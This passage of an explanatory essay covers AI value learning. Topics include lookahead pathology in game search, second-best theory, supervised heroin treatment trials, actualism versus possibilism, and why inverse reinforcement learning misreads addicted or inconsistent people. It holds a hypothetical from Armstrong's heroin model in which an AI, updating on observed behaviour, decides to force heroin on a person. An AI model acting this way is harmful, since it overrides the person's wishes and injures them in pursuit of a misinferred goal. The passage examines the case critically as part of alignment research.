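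Game programs show another effect of search. A chess program uses an evaluation function to score the positions at the limit of its search. It then works backwards using a procedure called minimax, assuming that it will pick the highest score on its own turns and that its opponent will pick the lowest.

A chess program can evaluate positions just by counting pieces, with a queen worth 9 and a pawn worth 1. At a search depth of one move, using the queen to capture a pawn scores +1 and a quiet move scores 0, so the program takes the pawn. At a depth of two, it finds that the opponent can take the queen, which lowers the capture's score to −8, so it plays the quiet move. The evaluation function, the rules and the legal moves are the same at both depths.

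Programmers long assumed that deeper search leads to better choices, and in chess and checkers it generally does. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) proved that it doesn't on infinitely many game trees. On these trees, unless the search reaches the end of the game, going deeper makes the choice more and more like picking a move at random.

Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, found the same effect in a game that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had devised for a different purpose. The board is a grid of squares, each randomly marked 1 or 0. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half, then the other does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square remains. If it is a 1, whoever moved last wins. The obvious evaluation function counts the 1s still on the board. With 15 moves left, a program that searched one move ahead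 picked the winning move over the losing one 58.8% of the time. When it searched 13 moves ahead, this fell to 50.1%. At 14 moves ahead, it could determine the outcome and was always right.

The evaluation function becomes much more accurate near the end of this game, so deeper searches used better information but still chose worse moves. Nau suspected that this happened because neighbouring positions were unrelated. In chess, a strong position usually leads to other strong positions, whereas in Pearl's game the two halves of a board are independent. To test this, he changed how the board was filled in so that each move made a position slightly stronger or weaker. Deeper search then helped. With 14 moves left, the share of correct choices rose from 87.7% at a depth of one to 98.1% at a depth of 12.

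The number of moves available on each turn matters as well. Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, simulated both kinds of game with seven moves left. The figures are the shares of correct choices between a winning move and a losing one:

| Search depth | Independent positions, 2 moves per turn | Independent positions, 5 moves per turn | Related positions, 5 moves per turn |
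|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.594 | 0.969 |
| 2 | 0.769 | 0.566 | 0.992 |
| 3 | 0.777 | 0.559 | 0.992 |
| 4 | 0.797 | 0.555 | 0.996 |
| 5 | 0.811 | 0.538 | 0.998 |
| 6 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Nau's explanation is that deep searches produce ties. Suppose each position at the search limit has a 30% chance of getting the highest possible score, independently of the rest, and there are five moves per turn. A position gets the highest score on the program's turn if any of the five positions that follow it has that score, and on the opponent's turn only if all five do. Two turns back from the search limit, the chance of the highest score is 40%. Four turns back it is 66%, and six turns back it is 98%. A program that searches that deep gives nearly every move the highest score, so it has to choose among them at random.

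Part of the fault is therefore in how minimax combines uncertain scores. Nau also treated the scores as probabilities of winning and combined them by the rules of probability. This removed the pathology and led to more correct choices, but in a tournament of 3,200 games it won only slightly more often than minimax. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) reports that modeling the evaluation function's errors realistically is enough to remove the pathology, which suggests that some of it comes from the simplified mathematics.

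But it does occur outside artificial games. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found situations where searching deeper led to worse choices in chess endgames, in a modified version of the board game kalah, and in the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle with no opponent. *Thinking Too Much* studies the same problem in programs that find routes across the maps of commercial computer games. Zuckerman and colleagues note, however, that in all popular games, programs that searched deeper almost always played better.

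Newer search methods can also make worse choices when they search more. Monte Carlo tree search, a family of methods that AlphaGo used to play Go, grows its tree one position at a time and averages the results of many trial runs. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) tested the most popular version on artificial games in which they could set how often a suboptimal move turns a winning position into a losing one. When every suboptimal move did this, a larger search budget led to worse choices in all the settings they tried, but the effect almost disappeared when only half did. In around 40 to 50% of the chess positions they sampled, more than nine in ten of the alternatives to the best move lost the advantage. They don't conclude that chess programs are pathological, since this rate varies during a game, but they recommend plotting decision quality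 against search budget before deploying such a system.

The evaluation function in these games forecasts who will win, so it is closer to long-run value than to reward. The programs' goal, winning, was correct throughout. If an optimizer could follow every plan to its end and score the outcomes with U, more search would never lower the expected U of its choice. But practical optimizers stop before the end and rely on forecasts, and reward models may include forecasts too. So when a stronger search reverses a choice, the new choice may be worse even by the standard of U.

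### What would rule a reversal out

Greater capability cannot reverse a choice if the worst plan that begins with one step scores higher than the best plan that begins with the other. The optimizer then chooses the same first step however many plans it has and however well it searches them. In the drug case, supplying meets this condition when U weights satisfied craving more than five times as heavily as flourishing, so a stable choice can be a sign of a very bad value model.

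A reversal is also impossible if everything the optimizer gains is worth the same after either step. This was the case when treatment added 50 points whether or not the man kept receiving the drug. Withholding the drug stayed 10 points behind, and would have stayed behind even with a treatment ten times as good. To rely on this, an engineer would have to know how future abilities will combine with present choices, which is hard to know before those abilities exist.

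A designer could instead score actions directly. Marklund and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes and deontological if it scores the agent's actions. Training a system to imitate people uses a deontological objective. If U penalizes supplying the drug by a fixed amount larger than any possible benefit, the helper will refuse at every level of foresight. But this only protects against actions that the rule describes correctly. A rule against giving opioids would also forbid buprenorphine, while a rule against giving heroin would allow a new drug with the same effects.

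Marklund and colleagues also point out that designers who chose imitation would give up an advantage of objectives that score outcomes, which can reward a system for curing cancer even if nobody knows how to do it. An imitator is limited to what people have shown it. If carers had no treatment to offer the man and gave him his drug, a helper trained to copy them would keep giving it to him after a treatment became available.

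## When supplying is the best a weak helper can do

A helper may "enable" a habit, that is, help someone continue something that damages them, because it has nothing better to offer. People usually mean the word as a criticism, but in the drug example, both the learned and the true values favoured supplying the drug when the chance of recovery, p, was below 0.05. Between 0.05 and 0.2, only the learned values favoured supplying it.

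Below 0.05, supplying the drug is a forced choice. The helper could still refuse, but refusing would leave the man worse off, and a helper with perfect values and the same abilities would also supply it. Between 0.05 and 0.2, supplying is a faulty choice, because a helper with the same abilities and the right values would refuse. We can tell a forced choice from a faulty one by asking whether the helper would act differently if its values were corrected and its abilities stayed the same.

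### The theory of the second best

A helper that can carry out only part of the best plan may do more good by choosing a different plan. If the best plan is to withhold the drug and treat the man, a helper without a treatment could still withhold the drug, but that may leave him worse off than supplying it. Many economists assumed that partly following the best plan was an improvement until 1956, when Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published "The General Theory of Second Best", which showed that when one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting the others is not necessarily the best choice.

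In welfare economics, an economy must meet several conditions to be efficient. One is that the price of each good equals its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008), the conventional wisdom was to meet these conditions wherever possible, even if other parts of the economy did not meet them. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that when something prevents an economy from meeting one condition, the others, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable".

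Suppose a train trip and a bus trip each cost £4 to provide, but a monopoly that nobody can regulate charges £6 for the train. The city sets the bus fare, and the textbook rule is to charge what the trip costs, £4. At that fare, someone who would enjoy the train £1 more than the bus takes the bus because it is £2 cheaper, even though both trips cost the same to provide. If everyone has to travel, a bus fare of £6 fixes this, because people then choose the trip they prefer. If some people could stay at home, a £6 fare would also discourage some worthwhile trips, so the best fare would be between £4 and £6.

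Lancaster's own illustration was similar. *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) quotes his description of an economy with a competitive sector, a monopoly that nobody could change, and a regulated monopoly. The best policy for the regulated monopoly was generally to charge more than marginal cost.

The same thing happens in the drug example. With good treatment, withholding the drug is the right choice. Without good treatment, and with p = 0.02, withholding scores 2 under the true values and supplying scores 5. But the theorem does not always justify abandoning a rule when part of a plan fails. At p = 0.1, withholding is still better under the true values, even though there is no treatment in that case either.

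*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens, 2020) separates the theorem's mathematics from its economic interpretation and extends it to moral and political principles. But the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that if we describe outcomes by the things that are valuable in themselves, and more of each is always better, the best achievable outcome may still be the one closest to the ideal.

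The drug example fits this suggestion. Take the ideal to be full flourishing (100) and full relief from craving (20, which counts for 5 under the true values). At p = 0.02, supplying falls short by 100 points, all of them flourishing. Withholding falls short by 103 points on average, 98 for flourishing and 5 for the lost relief, so it is further from the ideal. Withholding looks closer only if we compare actions, because the ideal plan also withholds the drug.

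### Trials of supervised heroin treatment

In medicine and public health, harm reduction means making drug use less dangerous for people who are not about to stop, for instance by giving them clean needles. In supervised heroin treatment, a clinic supplies the heroin itself.

*Diacetylmorphine versus Methadone for the Treatment of Opioid Addiction* (Oviedo-Joekes, Brissette and colleagues, 2009) tested this in Montreal and Vancouver. Diacetylmorphine is the active ingredient in heroin, and methadone is the standard substitute, an opioid taken by mouth. The participants injected opioids daily, had used them for at least five years, and had already tried treatment at least twice, including methadone. The researchers randomly assigned 115 of them to injectable heroin and 111 to methadone for a year. The heroin group injected themselves under supervision at a clinic, up to three times a day.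 Both groups could also get psychological, social and medical care.

After a year, 87.8% of the heroin group were abstinent or still in some form of treatment, compared with 54.1% of the methadone group. The heroin group's use of street heroin fell from 26.6 days a month to 5.3, and the methadone group's from 27.4 to 12.0.

Trials in Europe had similar results. Van den Brink and colleagues, in *Medical prescription of heroin to treatment resistant heroin addicts* (2003), compared heroin plus methadone with methadone alone in 549 people in six Dutch cities whom methadone had not helped enough. Strang and colleagues, in *Supervised injectable heroin or injectable methadone versus optimised oral methadone* (2010), studied 127 people in England who still injected street heroin on at least half the days despite six months or more of oral treatment.

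| Trial | Measure of success | Heroin | Methadone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 12 months | Less illicit drug use or other illegal activity | 67.0% | 47.7% |
| Netherlands, inhaled heroin, 12 months | Better physical, mental or social condition | 49.7% | 26.9% |
| Netherlands, injected heroin, 12 months | Better physical, mental or social condition | 55.5% | 31.2% |
| England, injected heroin, 26 weeks | At least half of urine tests free of street heroin | 72% | 27% |

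In all of these trials, the patients who got only methadone knew they were not getting heroin. Oviedo-Joekes and colleagues expected many people in the methadone group to drop out, because some had probably volunteered hoping to get heroin. Their figures on drug use also came from the patients' own reports. The English trial used urine tests and found an even larger gap, so false reporting is unlikely to explain the whole benefit.

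None of these trials included a group that got no opioid, so they don't directly compare supplying heroin with refusing it. They show that heroin worked better than methadone, an established treatment, for people whom methadone had already failed. Since methadone reduces the main risks of untreated dependence for patients who stay on it, refusing to supply any opioid would probably have led to worse results than either drug.

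The trials also don't support handing someone heroin to take home. In the Canadian trial, 16 of the 115 people in the heroin group had a life-threatening overdose or seizure, and all recovered because staff were there to treat them. A more capable helper can therefore also supply a drug more safely, but the drug example gave supplying a fixed score. If supervision raised the true value of supplying from 5 to 15, the true switching point would rise from 0.05 to 0.15, and supplying at p = 0.1 would no longer be a fault.

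### Whether supply prolongs dependence

The main objection to supplying heroin is that it prolongs dependence in people who might otherwise have recovered. In the Canadian trial, only one person in the heroin group and two in the methadone group were abstinent after a year. These numbers are too small to show whether heroin made abstinence less likely, but abstinence was rare even with good methadone treatment. Being supplied with heroin also didn't keep everyone on it, since 13 of the 115 people in the heroin group chose to switch to methadone during the year.

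In the Dutch trials, 94 of the 115 people who had benefited from heroin got rapidly worse when the clinics stopped supplying it. This suggests that heroin had controlled their problems without curing them, and that a clinic that starts supplying it may find it hard to stop. The result is also a reason not to stop while the heroin is working.

But some of the deterioration may not have been genuine. A letter to the *BMJ*, *Prescription of heroin to treatment resistant heroin addicts* (2004), points out that these patients knew they would have a fair chance of getting heroin again if they deteriorated without it, which gave them a reason to do badly or to report that they had.

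The Canadian clinics also stopped supplying heroin, after a year of treatment and a three-month transition. In a follow-up study, Oviedo-Joekes and colleagues (2014) suggest that patients who had stayed on injections might have kept their gains if treatment had continued. That is plausible, but they could not test it because injectable treatment was no longer available.

None of the four trials supplied heroin for much more than a year, so they can't show whether it prolongs dependence over a decade. In *Heroin to Treat Opioid Dependence*, the physician Richard Saitz (2009) also warns that frequent injections of a short-acting opioid may be worse for long-term health than the steadier levels of methadone. But he concludes that, from a health perspective, heroin could clearly have a role for some patients.

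The objection carries more weight for patients who still have good alternatives. Oviedo-Joekes and colleagues recommend methadone as the first choice for most people. According to Lintzeris, Strang and colleagues (2006), in *Methodology for the Randomised Injecting Opioid Treatment Trial (RIOTT)*, British guidance likewise reserves injectable opioids for patients who keep injecting heroin despite high-quality methadone treatment. Supplying heroin may be the best available choice for those patients but a mistake for someone who has never tried methadone.

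### Professor Procrastinate

So far, the limits on a helper have been external, such as the lack of an effective treatment. An agent's own future conduct can also limit what it achieves. Suppose a doctor could probably get a patient off heroin by ending his prescription and seeing him every week for a year. She is able to keep the appointments but won't, and without them he will relapse. If she continues to prescribe heroin, is she forced to, or is she choosing badly?

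Philosophers discuss this question using the case of Professor Procrastinate, which Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took up in the 1986 paper "Oughts, Options, and Actualism". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the original version to Holly Smith in 1978. A student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and reviews it, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If she agrees but never reviews it, the student will get no offer. She is able to review the paper, but if she agrees to, she won't.

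Actualists think she should decline, because declining would actually turn out better than agreeing. Possibilists think she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of actions she can perform. Both accept that she can review the paper and that she won't. They disagree about whether her future failure should count when we decide what she ought to do now. In the medical case, an actualist would tell the doctor to keep prescribing heroin, while a possibilist would tell her to stop prescribing it and keep the appointments.

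Possibilism can require someone to take the first step toward a disaster. Suppose the student will commit suicide if no job offer comes. The professor still won't review the paper, but a possibilist has to say she ought to agree to review it. Possibilists reply that she has an unconditional obligation to agree and do the review, and a conditional obligation to decline given that she won't do it. They can also say that a friend who knows her should advise her to decline, because that is the best thing the friend can do. The advice is sensible, but it means the friend should tell her to do something she ought not to do.

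Actualism has the opposite problem, because it can excuse people on account of their own bad character. The encyclopedia describes a murderer who could easily refrain from killing both today and tomorrow. But if he kills no one today, he will freely kill ten people tomorrow, while if he kills one person today, he will kill no one tomorrow. On the actualist view, he ought to kill someone today.

Jackson and Pargetter can reply that the murderer also ought to kill no one over the two days as a whole. In their example, Professor Procrastinate ought to decline, and she also ought to agree and then write the review. She can't do both, but they argue, in a passage that the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, that she can still do everything she ought. She ought to decline only because she wouldn't write the review if she agreed, so if she did agree and write it,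 she would have had no obligation to decline. This answer requires giving up the principle that anyone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.

Under a compromise called securitism, an agent's options are limited to what she can make sure of now. If the doctor could guarantee the appointments by deciding today to keep them, treatment is one of her options, and continuing to prescribe heroin is a faulty choice. If she would miss them whatever she decided today, treatment is not currently an option. Critics object that securitism also lets people escape obligations through bad character, since someone with bad enough habits can't make sure of much.

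### What an observer needs to know

The clinics in the Canadian trial supervised 89,924 heroin injections. To judge the clinics, an observer would also need to know that methadone had already failed these patients, that staff could treat an overdose, and what would probably have happened if the clinics had offered something else. Someone who saw only the number of injections might conclude that the clinics were doing enormous harm.

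Supplying a drug has to be compared with specific alternatives, because "not supplying" it covers several different plans. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man who could go to work, gamble at home, or kill someone at home, and who would kill someone if he didn't gamble. Gambling is better than what he would otherwise do, but going to work is better still. Similarly, supplying heroin may look justified compared with refusing it and offering nothing, but not compared with a treatment that the patient hasn't yet tried.

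An observer also has to decide what the judgement is for. In another passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), Jackson and Pargetter distinguish how to evaluate options from which options to consider. They write that the right set of options "depends on exactly which question you want the answer to". An observer deciding what should happen to the patient today should take the doctor's unreliability as given, and continuing the heroin may then be the safest choice. But to judge whether she is a good doctor, the observer should count the appointments she could keep but will miss among her options.

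Supplying the drug doesn't show that a helper's values are sound, even when it is the best the helper can do. At p = 0.02, a helper with perfect values and one that weights craving four times too heavily both supply the drug, so testing whether a weak system supplies it can't distinguish between them.

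## What value learners infer from addicted and inconsistent people

In the drug example, the learned values weighted satisfied craving four times too heavily. A learner could easily arrive at this weight by watching the man's choices. Suppose he has often had to choose between using the drug and entering treatment, and chose treatment only when it had more than a 20% chance of success. Using gives him 20 units of satisfied craving now, and recovery is worth 100 units later. If the learner assumes that he knows the odds and plans well, it infers that he values the two options equally when the chance is 20%. So 20w = 0.2 × 100, where w is the weight on satisfied craving, and the learner concludes that w is 1.

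Two other explanations fit the same choices with the correct weight, 0.25. The man may be impatient, and count recovery at a quarter of its value because it is months away. Or he may be pessimistic, and believe that treatment works only a quarter as often as it does. When the real chance of success is 20%, the three explanations give these scores:

| Explanation | Weight on craving | Weight on the future | Chance he believes in | Using | Treatment |
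|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He values relief highly | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 20 | 20 |
| He is impatient | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 5 | 5 |
| He is pessimistic | 0.25 | 1 | 0.05 | 5 | 5 |

In each case he switches to treatment at the same point, so no record of these choices can show which explanation is right. But the best way to help him depends on the explanation. If treatment really has a 10% chance of success, he is better off with the drug if he values relief highly, but better off trying treatment if he is impatient or pessimistic.

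Impatience may be part of what the man values if he always discounts the future in the same way. That interpretation is harder to defend if he ranks recovery above the drug when both are a month away, then reverses the ranking when the drug is in front of him. In that case his preferences conflict, and the learner has to select which one to satisfy.

### Inferring beliefs and biases along with values

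Most inverse reinforcement learning treats a person's departures from the best plan as random noise. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a learner that can also explain a choice by a false belief or by inconsistent discounting. It is meant for people such as a daily smoker who wishes to quit. A model might predict this person's behaviour well and still get their values wrong.

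The inconsistency they modelled is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, and a larger k means more impatience. With k = 1, a person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 counts as only $55. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because these count as about $3.44 and $3.23. On day 30, the person switches and takes the $100.

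A person like this is a naive planner if they assume their future self will rank the options as they do now, and a sophisticated planner if they predict the change and plan around it.

The learner's test world was a small grid of streets with places to eat. In one episode, an agent takes the shortest route toward a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. This is a poor plan whichever place the agent prefers, because the donut shop has a nearer branch. But a naive planner might well do it, setting out for the café and giving in to temptation when the donuts are close. A sophisticated planner with the same tastes takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop.

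The learner models many possible agents, each with its own tastes, beliefs about which places are open, discount rate, level of noise and way of planning. It uses the observed path to assign a probability to each combination, as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does for reward functions. From the donut episode, the learner infers that the agent is either naive or very erratic. If the agent is naive, it must prefer the café to the donuts, or it wouldn't have set out for the café, but not strongly enough to resist the donuts.

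The long route is also ambiguous. If it passes a noodle shop that is closed, the agent may have wanted noodles and not known.

In another test, the agent goes to the donut shop in two episodes and takes the long route to the café in a third. A learner without a model of inconsistency infers that the agent prefers donuts and attributes the café visit to noise. The learner that allows for temptation assigns a 59% probability to the agent preferring the café.

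Evans and colleagues then compared the learner with people. In the first experiment, 120 people rated explanations of the two routes, and the highest-rated were that the agent gave in to temptation and that it avoided temptation. But these people knew the agent had accurate information and had already seen it choose the café twice. Of the people without this background, 31 explained the donut episode in their own words and 40 explained the long route. They cited preferences and false beliefs more often than temptation, and the learner also rated those explanations higher.

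In the last experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes in which the agent mostly ate donuts, and 54% inferred that it preferred the café. This is close to the learner's 59%, but the learner's figure is a degree of confidence, not a share of respondents. People were divided about this very simple case, and the interval reported for their figure, 47% to 61%, includes an even split. Where people do agree with the learner, this may only mean that both make the same assumptions. Evans and colleagues acknowledge the problem and list finding a standard other than human judgement as a priority.

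### Good predictions from wrong values

Steinhardt and Evans made a similar comparison using Alice, the procrastinator who finishes her task on the last of nine days. They set the disutility of the work at 1 and had two learners estimate how much she valued finishing. One learner assumed she was rational apart from random noise, while the other allowed for hyperbolic discounting.

After six days of delay, the learner that assumed rationality assigned a very high probability to the task not being worth the effort to her. When she finished on the last day, its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. A rational person would do the task on the first day or never, so this learner could account for her whole record only as noise. The learner that allowed for discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task. An assistant that relied on the first learner's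 estimate on day six might have helped her relax for the rest of the week instead of helping her finish.

An engineer who picks the learner that best predicts behavior can also end up with the one that has the wrong values. In their example, someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 days correctly. A learner that correctly infers the goal could predict all 100, but if it makes two small errors about how the person gets there, it predicts only 98.

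The error matters when a shortcut appears. A person who wants the goal will take the shortcut, while the learner expects them to carry on with the boring task. A strong assistant that could finish the task in an afternoon might leave the person to do it, or even find them other boring tasks.

Steinhardt and Evans find it reasonable to argue that more detailed data would favour the true explanation. For instance, the way a student works through a textbook shows that they are preparing for an exam. But they point out that in language modelling, linguistic theory suggested that sentences have a tree structure, and models that ignored this structure predicted the next word better than models that used it. They add that much of the available data consists of short snapshots of many people, or records of what one person does online. A learner's data may show someone reading course notes every evening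 but not show the exam.

Bob, the smoker who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, presents a deeper problem. In the boring task, the wrong values eventually lead to a wrong prediction, but the theory that Bob values smoking keeps predicting his behavior correctly, even in situations that never arise. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard methods would not find his values even with unlimited data of this kind. People who judge that Bob is addicted and doesn't value smoking draw on their experience of addiction and their ideas about what is good for someone.

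### What counts as a mistake

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion even when he assumes that the learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He calls the task of using this table to work out what the person wants the "easy goal inference problem", and he considers it wide open.

The table lists what the person would do in every situation, but it doesn't mark any of the entries as mistakes. A system that only imitates the person doesn't need to know which entries are mistakes, but a system that is supposed to do better needs a model of human error to determine which behaviour to discard. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". He accepts that simple error models are good enough for narrow tasks such as driving, but doubts that they would work for running a company or designing a city.

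A better understanding of the brain may not settle the matter either. Christiano thinks that if scientists found a principled answer to what the human brain optimizes, it would most likely be something like reproductive success, which is not what most people want help with. A reader of his essay suggested that a system could protect a person's agency whenever their preferences are unclear. This would prevent some harms, but it gives little guidance in the drug case, where carers might disagree about whether supplying the drug respects the man's agency or helps to destroy it.

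Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), turn this difficulty into a mathematical result. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, biases included. The learner sees only the behaviour. Take a man who uses heroin whenever he can:

- He may value heroin and plan well.
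- He may value avoiding heroin and plan as badly as possible, always choosing the worst action by his own standard.
- He may value nothing at all, and have a planner that produces heroin use whatever his reward function is.

These explanations predict the same behaviour. The last kind of planner is enough to prove the general result, because it can be paired with any reward function. Watching the man in more situations doesn't help, since a planner can also account for what he does in those.

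Scientists usually deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the absurd explanations are among the simplest, because each needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. A realistic account of the man's biases would probably need a longer program. Reversing both the reward function and the way the planner uses it would produce a second account, with a program hardly longer than the first. The two reversals cancel out, so both accounts predict the same behaviour from opposite values. A preference for simplicity therefore can't show whether the man values recovery or its opposite.

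The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one any explanation could have the shortest program. More importantly, it applies to learners that make no assumptions about how people plan. Evans and colleagues assumed that their agents never preferred worse options to better ones, except through discounting, false beliefs or noise. Mindermann and Armstrong call such assumptions normative, because no amount of observation can establish them. They also note that people often agree about who is being irrational, so people must share many of these assumptions. A reward model trained on human judgements probably absorbs some of these assumptions from the judges, along with the judges' errors.

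### Armstrong's heroin model

Armstrong's heroin model shows what can happen when an AI's assumption about how people plan is wrong. The AI can force heroin on someone or leave them alone. The person then seeks or avoids heroin, strongly or mildly, or is indifferent to it. These reactions have almost no value in themselves, but the AI uses them as evidence of what the person wants.

Some of its hypotheses are simple. If the person mildly dislikes heroin, forcing it on them scores −1 and leaving them alone scores 1. If they strongly dislike it, the scores are −2 and 2. Other hypotheses are compound, with preferences that depend on what the AI does. For example, if the person strongly likes heroin when forced to take it and mildly prefers to avoid it otherwise, forcing it on them scores 2 and leaving them alone scores 1.

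At first, the AI gives each of the two simple dislike hypotheses a probability of 0.45. Together they contribute 0.45 × (−1) + 0.45 × (−2) = −1.35 to the expected score for forcing heroin, and +1.35 to the score for leaving the person alone. The remaining hypotheses share a probability of 0.1 and can change either total by at most 0.2, so the AI leaves the person alone.

The AI then learns that someone who has been forced to take heroin desperately seeks more, while someone left alone moderately avoids it. It assumes that people act rationally on their preferences, so only the compound hypothesis fits this behavior. Forcing heroin on the person now scores 2 and leaving them alone scores 1, so the AI forces heroin on them.

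The value model changed here, unlike in the drug example. If engineers had frozen it beforehand, learning about the reactions would not have changed the AI's choice.

Armstrong argues that forced heroin overrides what the person wants, so their desperate search for more isn't evidence of their values. The AI can't learn this by watching them, because any behaviour looks rational under a complicated enough set of preferences. Its behaviour gets worse as it becomes better at predicting people.

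A commenter on the post rightly objected that the person never decides whether the AI forces heroin on them, so lowering the score of every outcome that follows from force by 10 would not change any prediction about their behaviour. Forcing heroin would then score −8, and the AI would leave them alone. So the evidence doesn't by itself favour force. The AI's choice depends on how its designers compare scores between a world where it used force and one where it didn't, and the person's behaviour can't determine that comparison.

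### Preferences about preferences

Many people with an addiction say they wish they didn't want the drug, which is evidence about their values that a record of doses leaves out. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made such wishes central to his account of what a person is. The university notes *Frankfurt's Theory* explain that he distinguished ordinary desires from second-order volitions, which are desires about which of one's desires should lead to action. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants that desire not to lead to action. A "wanton" has no second-order volitions and doesn't care which desire he acts on.

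An unwilling addict and a wanton might take the same doses on the same days, and a learner that saw only the doses would infer the same values for both. If it could also learn what they want to want, it might give less weight to satisfying the unwilling addict's cravings.

In 1974 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed modelling an addict's reluctance as a preference among preferences. The addict prefers using to abstaining, but would prefer to have the opposite preference. One objection is that, on plausible assumptions, even a minimally rational agent must prefer the preferences they have. Roughly, if the addict prefers using, he should also prefer a desire that leads him to use over one that would stop him. If so, his reluctance may be something other than a preference, such as a judgement about what would be good for him, and a value learner would need a separate way to represent it.

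Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, formalizes a related idea, counting someone as liking a preference if they value behaving as though they held it. For example, an addict might value willingly turning down the drug more than willingly giving up a day of sobriety. Ji derives a unique representation from a set of axioms, and it includes the person's ideal preference over outcomes. But this theory is about how much people value the act of choosing, and a helper would still have to decide how much weight to give the ideal preference relative to the craving.

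It may also be wrong to always side with second-order desires. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, describes Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving isn't part of her true self. Knobe uses a reversed version of the case to challenge the idea that her second-order desire explains this feeling. Someone can also be wrong to disown a desire. A salesman who feels compelled to be honest might wish he could lie to customers without qualms, but an assistant should not conclude that his honesty is like an addiction.

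Steinhardt and Evans mention another source of evidence, the choices people make after long thought, advice or a trial period. This probably works for the unwilling addict, who would choose treatment on a calm day. It may not work for Bob if he would still be in denial after reflecting. Steinhardt and Evans also say that it is still hard to turn the idea into a practical and safe algorithm.

### What inconsistent discounting hides

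A learner might be unable to recover someone's values even if it is given their exact discount function. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) uses the example of joining a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits, which arrive one step later, have a reward of 30. Staying at home has a reward of 0.

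With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. A naive planner joins but doesn't exercise. A sophisticated planner foresees this and never joins, while a resolute planner, who sticks to the original plan, joins and exercises.

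Suppose that a learner watches the naive planner, and knows both that he is naive and that k is 1. The second column of this table gives another set of rewards that would lead to exactly the same behaviour:

| | True rewards | Alternative rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Benefits of exercise | 30 | 0 |
| Appeal of joining, at the start | 1 | 1 |
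| Appeal of exercising, after joining | −1 | −1 |
| Undiscounted total if he exercises | 13 | 0 |
| Undiscounted total if he joins and goes home | −1 | 1 |

With the alternative rewards, he likes owning a membership and gets nothing out of exercise. Each choice has the same appeal in both columns when he makes it, so even his random slips would be equally frequent, and watching him for longer wouldn't show which rewards he has. But an assistant that could get him to exercise by finding him a training partner should do so only if he has the true rewards.

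Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every environment of limited length. For any reward function, there is another that produces the same behaviour in a person who discounts hyperbolically but makes a different policy optimal for an agent that discounts consistently. The only exception is when the person and the agent discount the next step by exactly the same amount. The result holds even with infinite data, and for naive, sophisticated and resolute planners.

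Economists have tried to recover the discounting itself. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study people who give extra weight to the present and know that they do. They rely on exclusion restrictions, assumptions that some circumstance affects a choice in only one way. For example, news that a clinic will open next year might change a person's prospects without changing what the drug is worth to them today. Under these assumptions, the data usually determine the discount factors, but precise estimates are hard to get because such data don't capture preference reversals well. Knowing the discount factors also wouldn't resolve the ambiguity about rewards in the gym example.

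Beliefs add to the difficulty. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for the number of unknowns in a person's rewards, beliefs and discount rate. For a person who faces 10 situations with two possible actions in each, the formula gives 211 unknowns. Complete knowledge of their behaviour would provide only 10 numbers, the probability of choosing the first action in each situation. Researchers close the gap with assumptions, such as a reward formula with only a few parameters. They may also assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which is doubtful for a man who has relapsed five times and is convinced that treatment never works.

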